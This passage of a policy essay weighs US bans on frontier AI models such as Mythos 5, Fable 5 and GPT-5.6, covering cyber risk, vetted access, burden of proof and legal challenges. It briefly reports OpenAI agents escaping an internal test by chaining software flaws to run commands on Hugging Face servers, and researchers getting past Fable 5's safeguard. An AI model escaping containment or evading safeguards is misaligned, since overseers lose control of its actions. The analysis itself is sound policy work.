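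This is a serious objection to any ban that assumes only the newest model is dangerous. But the firms were searching programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, and flaws are easier to find when you know where to look. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control in any of the 41 exploit tests, which suggests that in July *r* was much lower for exploiting flaws than for finding them. R Street Institute describes GLM-5.2 as within one percentage point of leading American models, but CAISI's tests put it four to six months behind.

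R Street also argues that the June shutdown gave Chinese developers an opportunity and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American models. A lawful user, such as a developer in Jakarta, who moves to a Chinese model may not come back when the ban ends. This does not increase *h* directly, but it could make future American safeguards and restrictions less effective because fewer people would use the models they cover.

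Lambert accepts that open models trail closed ones and considers the delay useful. In Interconnects, he estimated the delay at 6 to 18 months, long enough to study a new ability in a closed model before everyone has it. He opposed a national ban on open models because another country would then build the best ones, and the country with the ban would lose its influence over them. He conceded that cyber abilities might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights becomes morally questionable.

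The more recent cyber estimates are four to seven months, which is less time than Lambert expected. His argument about influence applies most strongly to a permanent ban on all open models. It applies less to delaying one unusually dangerous model, since a country does not lose its open-source industry by holding back a single release for three months. A country also has little influence over how people use a model once its weights are public, wherever the developer is based.

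Uren goes further than either, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. Yet in the same newsletter he defends police takedowns of criminal networks that soon reappear, because the takedowns make criminals lose time and trust one another less. He compares this work to mowing a lawn. A temporary ban could be worthwhile for the same reason if it does little to hinder defenders.

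### Danger that stays inside the company

A ban on release leaves the model with its developer. Employees can still use it, thieves can still steal its weights, and it can still escape. A ban would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking out of an internal test in July. According to Stout, the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws and gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

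A company banned from selling a model would probably have used it internally anyway, so most of the danger inside the company exists with or without the ban. This weakens an objection critics may raise, that a ban moves the danger from the public into the company. A ban adds to the internal danger only by changing what the company does. For example, a developer that uses 60 per cent of its chips to serve customers might move some of those chips to its own research after losing a product. More copies of the model would then be working inside the company, possibly on building its successor. If the ban lasted, though, the lost revenue would leave the developer with less money for chips and research.

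A ban also reduces outside scrutiny. Jailbreak hunters found weaknesses in Fable 5 within days of its release, and the shutdown interrupted their work. If powerful models stay private for long periods, officials and independent researchers may take longer to learn about new dangers. A government that blocks a release because of what the model can do therefore has good reason to inspect how the company itself uses it, and to restrict that use if necessary.

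### What agreement between states would change

Under the original figures, harm rises by 10 units if the United States blocks a model while a Chinese substitute with an *r* of 0.75 stays available. If China blocks its model too, and the next-best substitute has an *r* of 0.2, the two bans together prevent 34 units of harm. Both countries gain from acting together if they share these effects equally.

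Commercial competition could still break the agreement. In this example, each country's share of the benefit is 17, compared with a loss of 5 if only one acts. A country that kept its model on the market would be better off if the extra business were worth more than 22 units to it. Officials would therefore have to value the security benefit highly or find a way to penalize countries that break the agreement.

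Cheating would be easy to detect if the agreement covered only open releases, since a developer cannot publish weights in secret. A promise not to train or use a dangerous model would be much harder to check. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will secretly train a powerful model for its own army and police. An agreement on releases would not prevent that, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

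China's position is uncertain. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) describes meetings where Chinese officials and technology companies discussed restricting overseas access to the country's best models, both open and closed. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interprets this as Beijing wanting the kind of control Washington has over models like Mythos. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that Moonshot still published K3's weights later that month. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese AI companies said the government was not pressuring them to close their models.

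If China restricted foreign access to its models for its own reasons, American bans would become more effective without a treaty. A formal agreement looks harder. In July, China launched a new international AI organisation with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. In its statement, Anthropic nevertheless treats limited cooperation on biological weapons as possible, because an epidemic would threaten China too. The shared interest is less clear for hacking, since each government may want to keep tools it can use against the other.

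## What defenders lose, and whether a milder measure would do

A security team and a criminal gang search a browser for flaws in much the same way, but the team repairs the flaws it finds while the gang exploits them. A ban takes the model away from both. The defenders' loss, *d* in the formula for a ban's net effect, depends on what they could have done with the model in the time available.

### Which side gains

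Researchers compare attackers and defenders by the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines by how much each side must invest to win. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual reasons for thinking that AI favours attackers. Attackers need only one exploit that works, while defenders must stop every attack. Attackers can also retry after a failure, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may lose its systems.

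*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) also tested AI agents against each other in 23 contests where both sides attacked and defended live systems. Defending agents patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, and attacking agents got into 28.3 per cent of the systems they targeted. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. The results are good evidence that attackers do not always win. But the contests lasted only 15 minutes, too short for most long attacks to succeed, so they are a poor guide to intrusions that take weeks.

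In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the cybersecurity practitioner Saxe argues that better models help defenders more than attackers, because attackers could already break into most networks. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, he writes, AI should have caused a surge in breaches by now, and it has not. This is reasonable evidence about older models but weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which attackers have never been able to use freely.

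How much a model helps defenders depends largely on who gets it first. If a browser's developers have it for a month before anyone else, they can repair flaws that attackers do not yet know about. If both sides get it on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws as soon as they find them, while defenders still have to write, test and distribute each repair. Rushing repairs is also dangerous. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

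A head start is also useless without a defence to prepare. A software repair can reach millions of computers in days, at almost no cost per copy, but a vaccine is slow to produce and health workers must give it to people one at a time. Giving vaccine researchers a model a month early would therefore protect people much less than giving browser developers the same head start. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that governments may need to screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment before a dangerous model exists.

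### What Mozilla fixed in Firefox

The clearest evidence of what defenders can do with early access comes from Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

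An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so any one of these 271 flaws would not usually be enough to take over a computer. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out which flaws would work. The model also repeatedly tried one known route out of the browser's protected area and failed, because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of the program.

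The value of Mythos Preview to Mozilla, like its value to an attacker, depends on how much could be done without it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. Mozilla then built its own system for directing models and found more with Opus 4.6. It attributes the later increase in flaws found to better models and better ways of using them. If a government had blocked Mythos Preview in April, Firefox would therefore have lost fewer than 271 repairs, though probably still many.

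### Flaws found but not fixed

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, and the results for those programs look very different. Anthropic has used its models to search such programs for flaws, which it reports privately to their maintainers. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from its current version (Anthropic, 2026).

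| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in five months, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled. These reports cover only part of what the models found. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed about one in six. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed, so false alarms do not explain the backlog.

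The comparison is approximate. The November totals include flaws found by any Claude model, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had just removed many duplicates. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But the security company VulnCheck found several patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, so Anthropic's work may not have led to all 629.

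In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already acknowledged the patching problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to report them more slowly. Anthropic's dashboard now gives details of flaws once their disclosure period ends, which partly answers the complaint about withheld details.

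A ban on a flaw-finding model does less harm to defenders who already know of more flaws than they can repair. Suppose volunteers can repair 20 flaws a month and already have reports of 200. If they lose the model for a month, they will still repair 20. A company that repairs everything it finds would lose a month of repairs. The June shutdown therefore probably did the most damage at well-staffed organisations like Mozilla, and the least at projects that were already behind on repairs.

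In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, called the shutdown reckless but also wrote that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort reports and write patches. If he is right, returning the model would help overworked maintainers only if it did some of that work, which it can. Anthropic reports that many of its partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. Companies had also used the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work that fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

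Finding flaws is sometimes slower than patching them. In the mathematical model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers' activity stays under control only if defenders can both find and patch flaws faster than it grows. In one example, AI speeds up patching so much that finding flaws becomes the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. Blocking a flaw-finding model would then do much more harm than it would in today's open-source projects.

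### The test of necessity

A ban fails the test of necessity if a less restrictive measure would give nearly the same protection. Courts in many countries apply a version of this test when a government limits people's rights, and Article 93 of the EU's AI Act requires restrictions on a model to be "necessary and appropriate".

It is hard to decide what counts as "nearly". If a milder measure had to protect people exactly as well as a ban, almost every ban would pass, because letting anyone use a model carries some risk. It is more useful to compare the extra protection from a ban with the extra losses it causes. In the earlier example where attackers had only a poor substitute, a ban stopped 84 units of harm a month and kept defenders from preventing 50. The table compares that ban with a measure that lets only vetted defenders use the model.

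| Measure | Harm by attackers stopped | Harm defenders no longer prevent | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 84 | 50 | +34 |
| Vetted access, with few leaks | 80 | 15 | +65 |
| Vetted access, with serious leaks | 40 | 15 | +25 |

The ban passes the test if leaks are serious but fails if there are few, because it then stops only four more units of harm than vetted access, while defenders lose 35. Vetted access is the better choice as long as it stops more than 49 units of harm. The decision therefore depends on how well the vetting works, which officials can investigate, and not on whether the model is dangerous in general.

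The shutdown of Mythos 5 looks hard to justify by this test. Anthropic had already offered the model only to selected organisations, and on 26 June the government chose vetted access too, letting more than 100 American organisations resume using it. The government could perhaps have started with such a list on 12 June. Officials could answer that they suspected one of Anthropic's partners of having ties to China, so they no longer trusted the company's choices and needed two weeks to check the names. That would justify suspending the doubtful partners at once, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off an American power company that nobody suspected.

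For Fable 5, the obvious milder measure was to send every cybersecurity request to a weaker model until Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, which would have let people keep using Fable 5 for other work. But the Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguard that diverted such requests, so officials had some reason to doubt that a broader version would work. Whether it would have been enough depends on what else the researchers' technique could get Fable 5 to do, which remains in dispute.

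### What the milder measures can do

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Problems that testers missed | A small first group may not reveal them |
| Early access for government and infrastructure operators | Flaws that defenders can repair in time | Some defenders lack the staff to use it |
| Identity checks | Criminals posing as ordinary customers | Front companies and stolen accounts |
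| Blocking some functions | A particular kind of misuse | Jailbreaks, and lost legitimate research |
| Fixed delay | Too little time to test or repair | Achieves nothing if nobody uses the time |

Early access for defenders has had the largest trial, through Project Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had proposed something similar a year earlier, a "rapid response force" of organisations whose software many others rely on. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually, far more than it could vet in the same way.

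Outsiders can still gain access to a model released only to vetted users. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reports that members of a Discord group reached Mythos through a supplier's systems after guessing its web address. They appear to have been hobbyists, but a foreign intelligence service might have done the same. A short list of users also shows attackers whom to target. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* therefore argues that vetted-access programmes work only if the models are secure.

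Identity checks, which Anthropic and OpenAI already use for security professionals, can cover many more people than a partner programme. They protect against criminals who want to stay anonymous, but work less well against a state that can set up a convincing company.

Blocking some of a model's functions works better in biology than in cybersecurity. Most people never need help with advanced virology, and defenders cannot turn early access into a vaccine within weeks, so the public loses little immediate protection when those functions are withheld, although useful research does slow down. In cybersecurity, defenders need many of the same functions as attackers, so a broad block also removes much of the model's defensive value.

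A fixed delay ends without another decision, but its length has to match the amount of patching to be done. Thirty days is about twice the average time that Anthropic reported for patching a serious flaw. That is enough for a company with few flaws and the staff to fix them, but not for volunteers with a year's backlog.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares such a delay to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time but does not cure anyone. They point out that China suppressed Covid-19 for two years without vaccinating enough vulnerable people, and suffered a wave of deaths when it lifted its restrictions. They want governments to pay for tools and engineers that hospitals and utilities can use. A US health agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

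Others would put repairing weak systems ahead of restricting models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep models from attackers divert money and attention from these repairs. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency by $700 million for 2027. Spending on repairs is the only alternative here that takes nothing away from anyone. But it works slowly, so it cannot replace a restriction when a dangerous model is due for release next week. A government that delays a release while cutting the agency meant to use the extra time has a weak claim that the delay is necessary.

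### The restriction of GPT-5.6

The US government used a milder measure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

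OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on Wednesday 24 June. That day he also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who warned the company not to proceed without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period.

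The preview opened on Friday 26 June to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the group to be so small or the government to approve each customer. OpenAI described the process as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback, which sounds more like consultation than approval.

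In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its announcement of the most powerful version, OpenAI wrote that this kind of arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company still complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI also argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software Google's Chrome is based on, the model found flaws and some components of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing the model in stages.

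The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Mitchell that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and two days later OpenAI released the model to the public, ending limits that had lasted 13 days. A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's warning to Altman.

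This delay was much easier to defend under the test of necessity than the order against Anthropic. It was short, some customers could use the model throughout, and nobody lost a product they already relied on. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks. If some of them strengthened the safeguards, the delay may have prevented harm.

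Government approval of individual customers is harder to justify. If officials mainly needed time to test the safeguards, OpenAI could have chosen 20 or even 200 trustworthy companies itself. Government approval would add protection only if officials knew something about a customer that OpenAI did not, such as a hidden link to a foreign intelligence service. Even then, officials could have objected to those particular customers and left the others alone.

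The practice may have continued after GPT-5.6. In mid-July the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and officials would find and fix software flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC, the clearinghouse would also let the White House decide which companies can use new models. A White House official again said that the companies make those decisions.

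### Who gets early access

Vetted access gives some organisations an advantage over others, whoever does the vetting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with the model can find flaws that its competitors miss and sell products they cannot match. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, while many hospitals, ports and utilities lack the money and staff to use such a model even if they get it.

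It makes sense to start with large suppliers because their repairs protect everyone who installs them. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, the update protects even hospitals that have never heard of Mythos. A small hospital might gain more from such repairs than from using the model itself. But Mozilla cannot find a badly configured server at the hospital, so the hospital still needs help of its own. The argument for starting with large suppliers doesn't apply to a firm that would use the model mainly to improve its own products.

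The complaint becomes more serious when officials choose who gets access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), Rep. Lori Trahan objected that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or oversight. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warn that without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government could discriminate between companies and leave those it excludes with no remedy. OpenAI had not named its approved customers when the preview opened, so outsiders could not check whether officials had favoured political friends. This left room for favouritism, but it is not evidence that any took place.

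Foreign governments have a similar complaint. Germany's central bank argued in April that European banks could not properly test their defences without Mythos, The Next Web reported. At the start of June, Anthropic was preparing to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model. A month later, after the shutdown, the European Commission was still negotiating for access and relying on an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Excluding allies also harms Americans, because they use software that people in other countries maintain.

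Published criteria would address much of this. Officials or developers could rank applicants by how many people depend on their systems, how quickly they can repair the flaws they find, and how well they can protect the model from theft. Large firms would still rank high on all three, so a fair scheme might reserve some places for hospitals and utilities and pay for the engineers they need. A rejected applicant could at least see which requirement it had failed to meet.

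## Who must prove what, and by what procedure

Tests of a new model may not be enough for its developer to show that it is safe or for the government to show that it is dangerous. In that case, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. The standard of proof is how much evidence that side needs.

### Two burdens of proof

American drug law requires a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a similar rule for AI. Developers would need permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer it over the internet, and would have to support their case with extensive tests and an analysis of possible threats. The alternative is to let developers release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous, much as a prosecutor has to prove a crime.

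Suppose a company wants to release a model called Tern. In a small trial, three of 20 beginners complete a dangerous biological task with Tern's help, compared with one of 20 without it. The difference could be luck. After considering all the evidence, independent evaluators put the chance that Tern is dangerous at 20 per cent. If the company must prove that Tern is safe, officials block the release, because a 20 per cent chance of danger is far from proof of safety. The company can release Tern if the government must prove danger, because Tern is probably safe.

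The better rule depends on the stakes. Suppose blocking Tern would lose $1 billion in benefits if it is safe, and releasing it would do either $2 billion or $10 billion of net harm if it is dangerous. Officials could also issue an emergency order that blocks Tern for 45 days while they test it. The delay would lose $100 million in benefits if Tern is safe, and the tests would have a 75 per cent chance of correctly establishing whether it is. If the tests were inconclusive, the burden of proof would determine whether Tern could be released.

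| Rule | Expected loss if the harm would be $2 billion | Expected loss if the harm would be $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government must prove danger | $0.40 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Company must prove safety | $0.80 billion | $0.80 billion |
| 45-day order that lapses unless the government proves danger | $0.18 billion | $0.58 billion |
| 45-day order that continues unless the company proves safety | $0.26 billion | $0.26 billion |

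Both emergency orders do better than either permanent rule, but only because the tests are informative. If the tests were uninformative, an order that lapsed would only add the cost of the delay. The figures in the table also suggest that, after the 45 days, the company should bear the burden of proof if a dangerous release would do more than $3.6 billion of harm, and the government should bear it otherwise.

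The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden. Tern has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, so the company could release it if the company had to show only that it was more likely safe than not. The government could block the same release if it had to show only a 10 per cent chance of danger. A law that puts the burden on the government can therefore be stricter than one that puts it on the company.

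A developer that has to prove safety has a good reason to run large, careful trials. If the government has to prove danger, the developer may prefer not to look for it. But a drug company seeks approval for particular uses of a medicine, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so nobody could prove it safe in every use. A workable rule would have to name the harms the developer must rule out. Such a rule would also favour large companies, which can afford more tests.

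A law can require the developer to hand over its evidence and the government to justify any ban. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, because its final orders would expire unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed them based on new findings. Officials could still renew a weak order repeatedly, but they would have to defend it each time.

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not have to prove anything before issuing his order. In practice, the burden of proof fell on Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials before he would lift the order but did not know what standard it had to meet.

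### The export-control letter

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter.

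The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, including Nvidia. But those letters usually concerned exports to particular parties or countries, while the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown considers that breadth unprecedented, although it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

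It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

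Harvard Law Review notes that users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on those answers. That reply is weakened by the regulations, which do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the version a computer runs) as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department has a stronger case about Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights.

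#### Disclosure and appeal

The department does not normally publish is-informed letters. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. At the same hearing, Rep. Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

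Customers had even less information than Anthropic. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Rothrock (2026) says his small legal-software company, Legion, learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of four large projects. The directive gave customers no way to ask for their access back. Rothrock does not oppose careful review of powerful models, but says a business cannot plan around rules it cannot see.

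Anthropic had limited options for an appeal. Export regulations let a company appeal many of the bureau's decisions to Under Secretary Kessler, but his superior had signed the letter. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution.

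Legion brought such a challenge on 23 June and asked for an immediate injunction. The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case, so no court has decided whether the order was lawful or whether access to a model is an export.

### Whether a ban restrains speech

A prior restraint is a government action that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

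Opponents of release bans often cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and a federal district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with the district court that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on people who publish encryption source code. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, did not set a firm deadline for every case and barred courts from reviewing the final decision.

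The June letter had similar faults, since it gave no criteria or end date and left little room for review. But *Bernstein* is not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read and discuss. A model's weights are billions of numbers that people cannot read that way, so they are more like object code.

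Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think it also protects what people write with a model's help, though not the model as a speaker with rights of its own. They distinguish two kinds of restraint:

- **A ban on publishing AI research** would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
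- **A requirement to get approval before releasing a model** would be an administrative prior restraint, like a licensing scheme. They think courts would probably allow it if it had adequate procedural safeguards.

Mark and Scher support approval rules, which gives their warnings about the legal obstacles some credibility. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Their confidence that approval rules would survive also depends on safeguards that the June order lacked. Their paper is therefore a much stronger argument for a well-designed statute than for another letter like Lutnick's.

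Users may have a free-speech claim of their own even if model weights are not speech. A lawyer who drafts a brief with Fable 5 is producing speech, and a ban makes that harder. A court could respond that the ban restricts a tool rather than an opinion, and that other models remain available. That argument would be weaker if officials had blocked a model because of the political views in its outputs.

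No court has decided whether model weights are speech, whether blocking an AI model's release is a prior restraint, or, if it is, how strong the government's evidence of danger would have to be.

### The secret review framework

At the end of July, officials finished the review framework required by Executive Order 14409. It is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The White House went through it with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

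Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended those meetings. Axios reported that it does not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk. Officials from several parts of the government would take part in a review of up to 30 days. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. The limit on employees' access would restrict the model's use inside the company, which a ban on release does not.

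The public still does not know how officials decide which models pose a national security risk, which companies take part, or what happens if officials and a developer disagree. The White House has not disclosed which "trusted partners" get early access, or whether they include foreign governments.

#### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was using. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order provides for classifying only the method of testing models, not the framework or the process for choosing partners.

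On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny reports four grounds: national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The national security exemption covers only classified information. But a White House official quoted in the memorandum had earlier suggested that the framework was unclassified, saying this did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the framework later.

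The list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, about which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. Officials were therefore still clearing individual partners two months after the public release of GPT-5.6.

The lawsuit is only about access to records. If Protect Democracy wins, the public may learn the government's legal theory, but the court will not have decided whether that theory is correct.

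#### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Hackers would learn from a list of trusted partners which organisations have the most powerful models. Officials say they compiled it from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes, and companies might share less if they expected publication. Governments also commonly keep their lawyers' advice confidential so that officials can ask frank questions.

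These reasons apply to test questions, customer names and legal advice, but they are much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the deadlines, or the name of the official who decides. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish the seven-page framework with sensitive passages blacked out, but it told Protect Democracy that no part could be released separately.

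Secrecy also gives companies that attended the briefings an advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that some developers of open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit a model. They feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

#### Why critics call it licensing

Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed it without statutory authority, in which case the disclaimer gave up no presidential power.

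The disclaimer also does not limit export-control law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now understand his bureau can restrict their models if they bypass the order's process. His testimony is the best evidence for the critics' view, because it ties a supposedly voluntary review to a penalty.

Companies have other reasons to take part. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir points out that the test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can learn the answer only by dealing with the government. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. But hightechir adds that the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to take part.

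The administration's defenders can point out that a licence is a legal requirement, and that no published rule makes it illegal to release a model without a review. Critics who call the review a licence therefore accurately describe the pressure on companies but not their legal duties. A company that gives in to a request also has no decision to challenge in court, as it would if it had been refused a licence.

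### Selective use and the dispute over military AI

Officials who can block a model without published criteria could use the power to punish a company they dislike. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that an administration reviewing models before release could extract concessions from developers because it could hold up their revenue. The government's record with Anthropic gives grounds for this concern.

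Before the June order, Anthropic and the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) had argued for months over military uses of Claude. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

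Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Two courts have since ruled on the government's measures:

- **California, 27 August.** In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that officials had denied the company a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
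- **Washington, D.C., 25 September.** The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

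Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He agrees that courts should review national security claims, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

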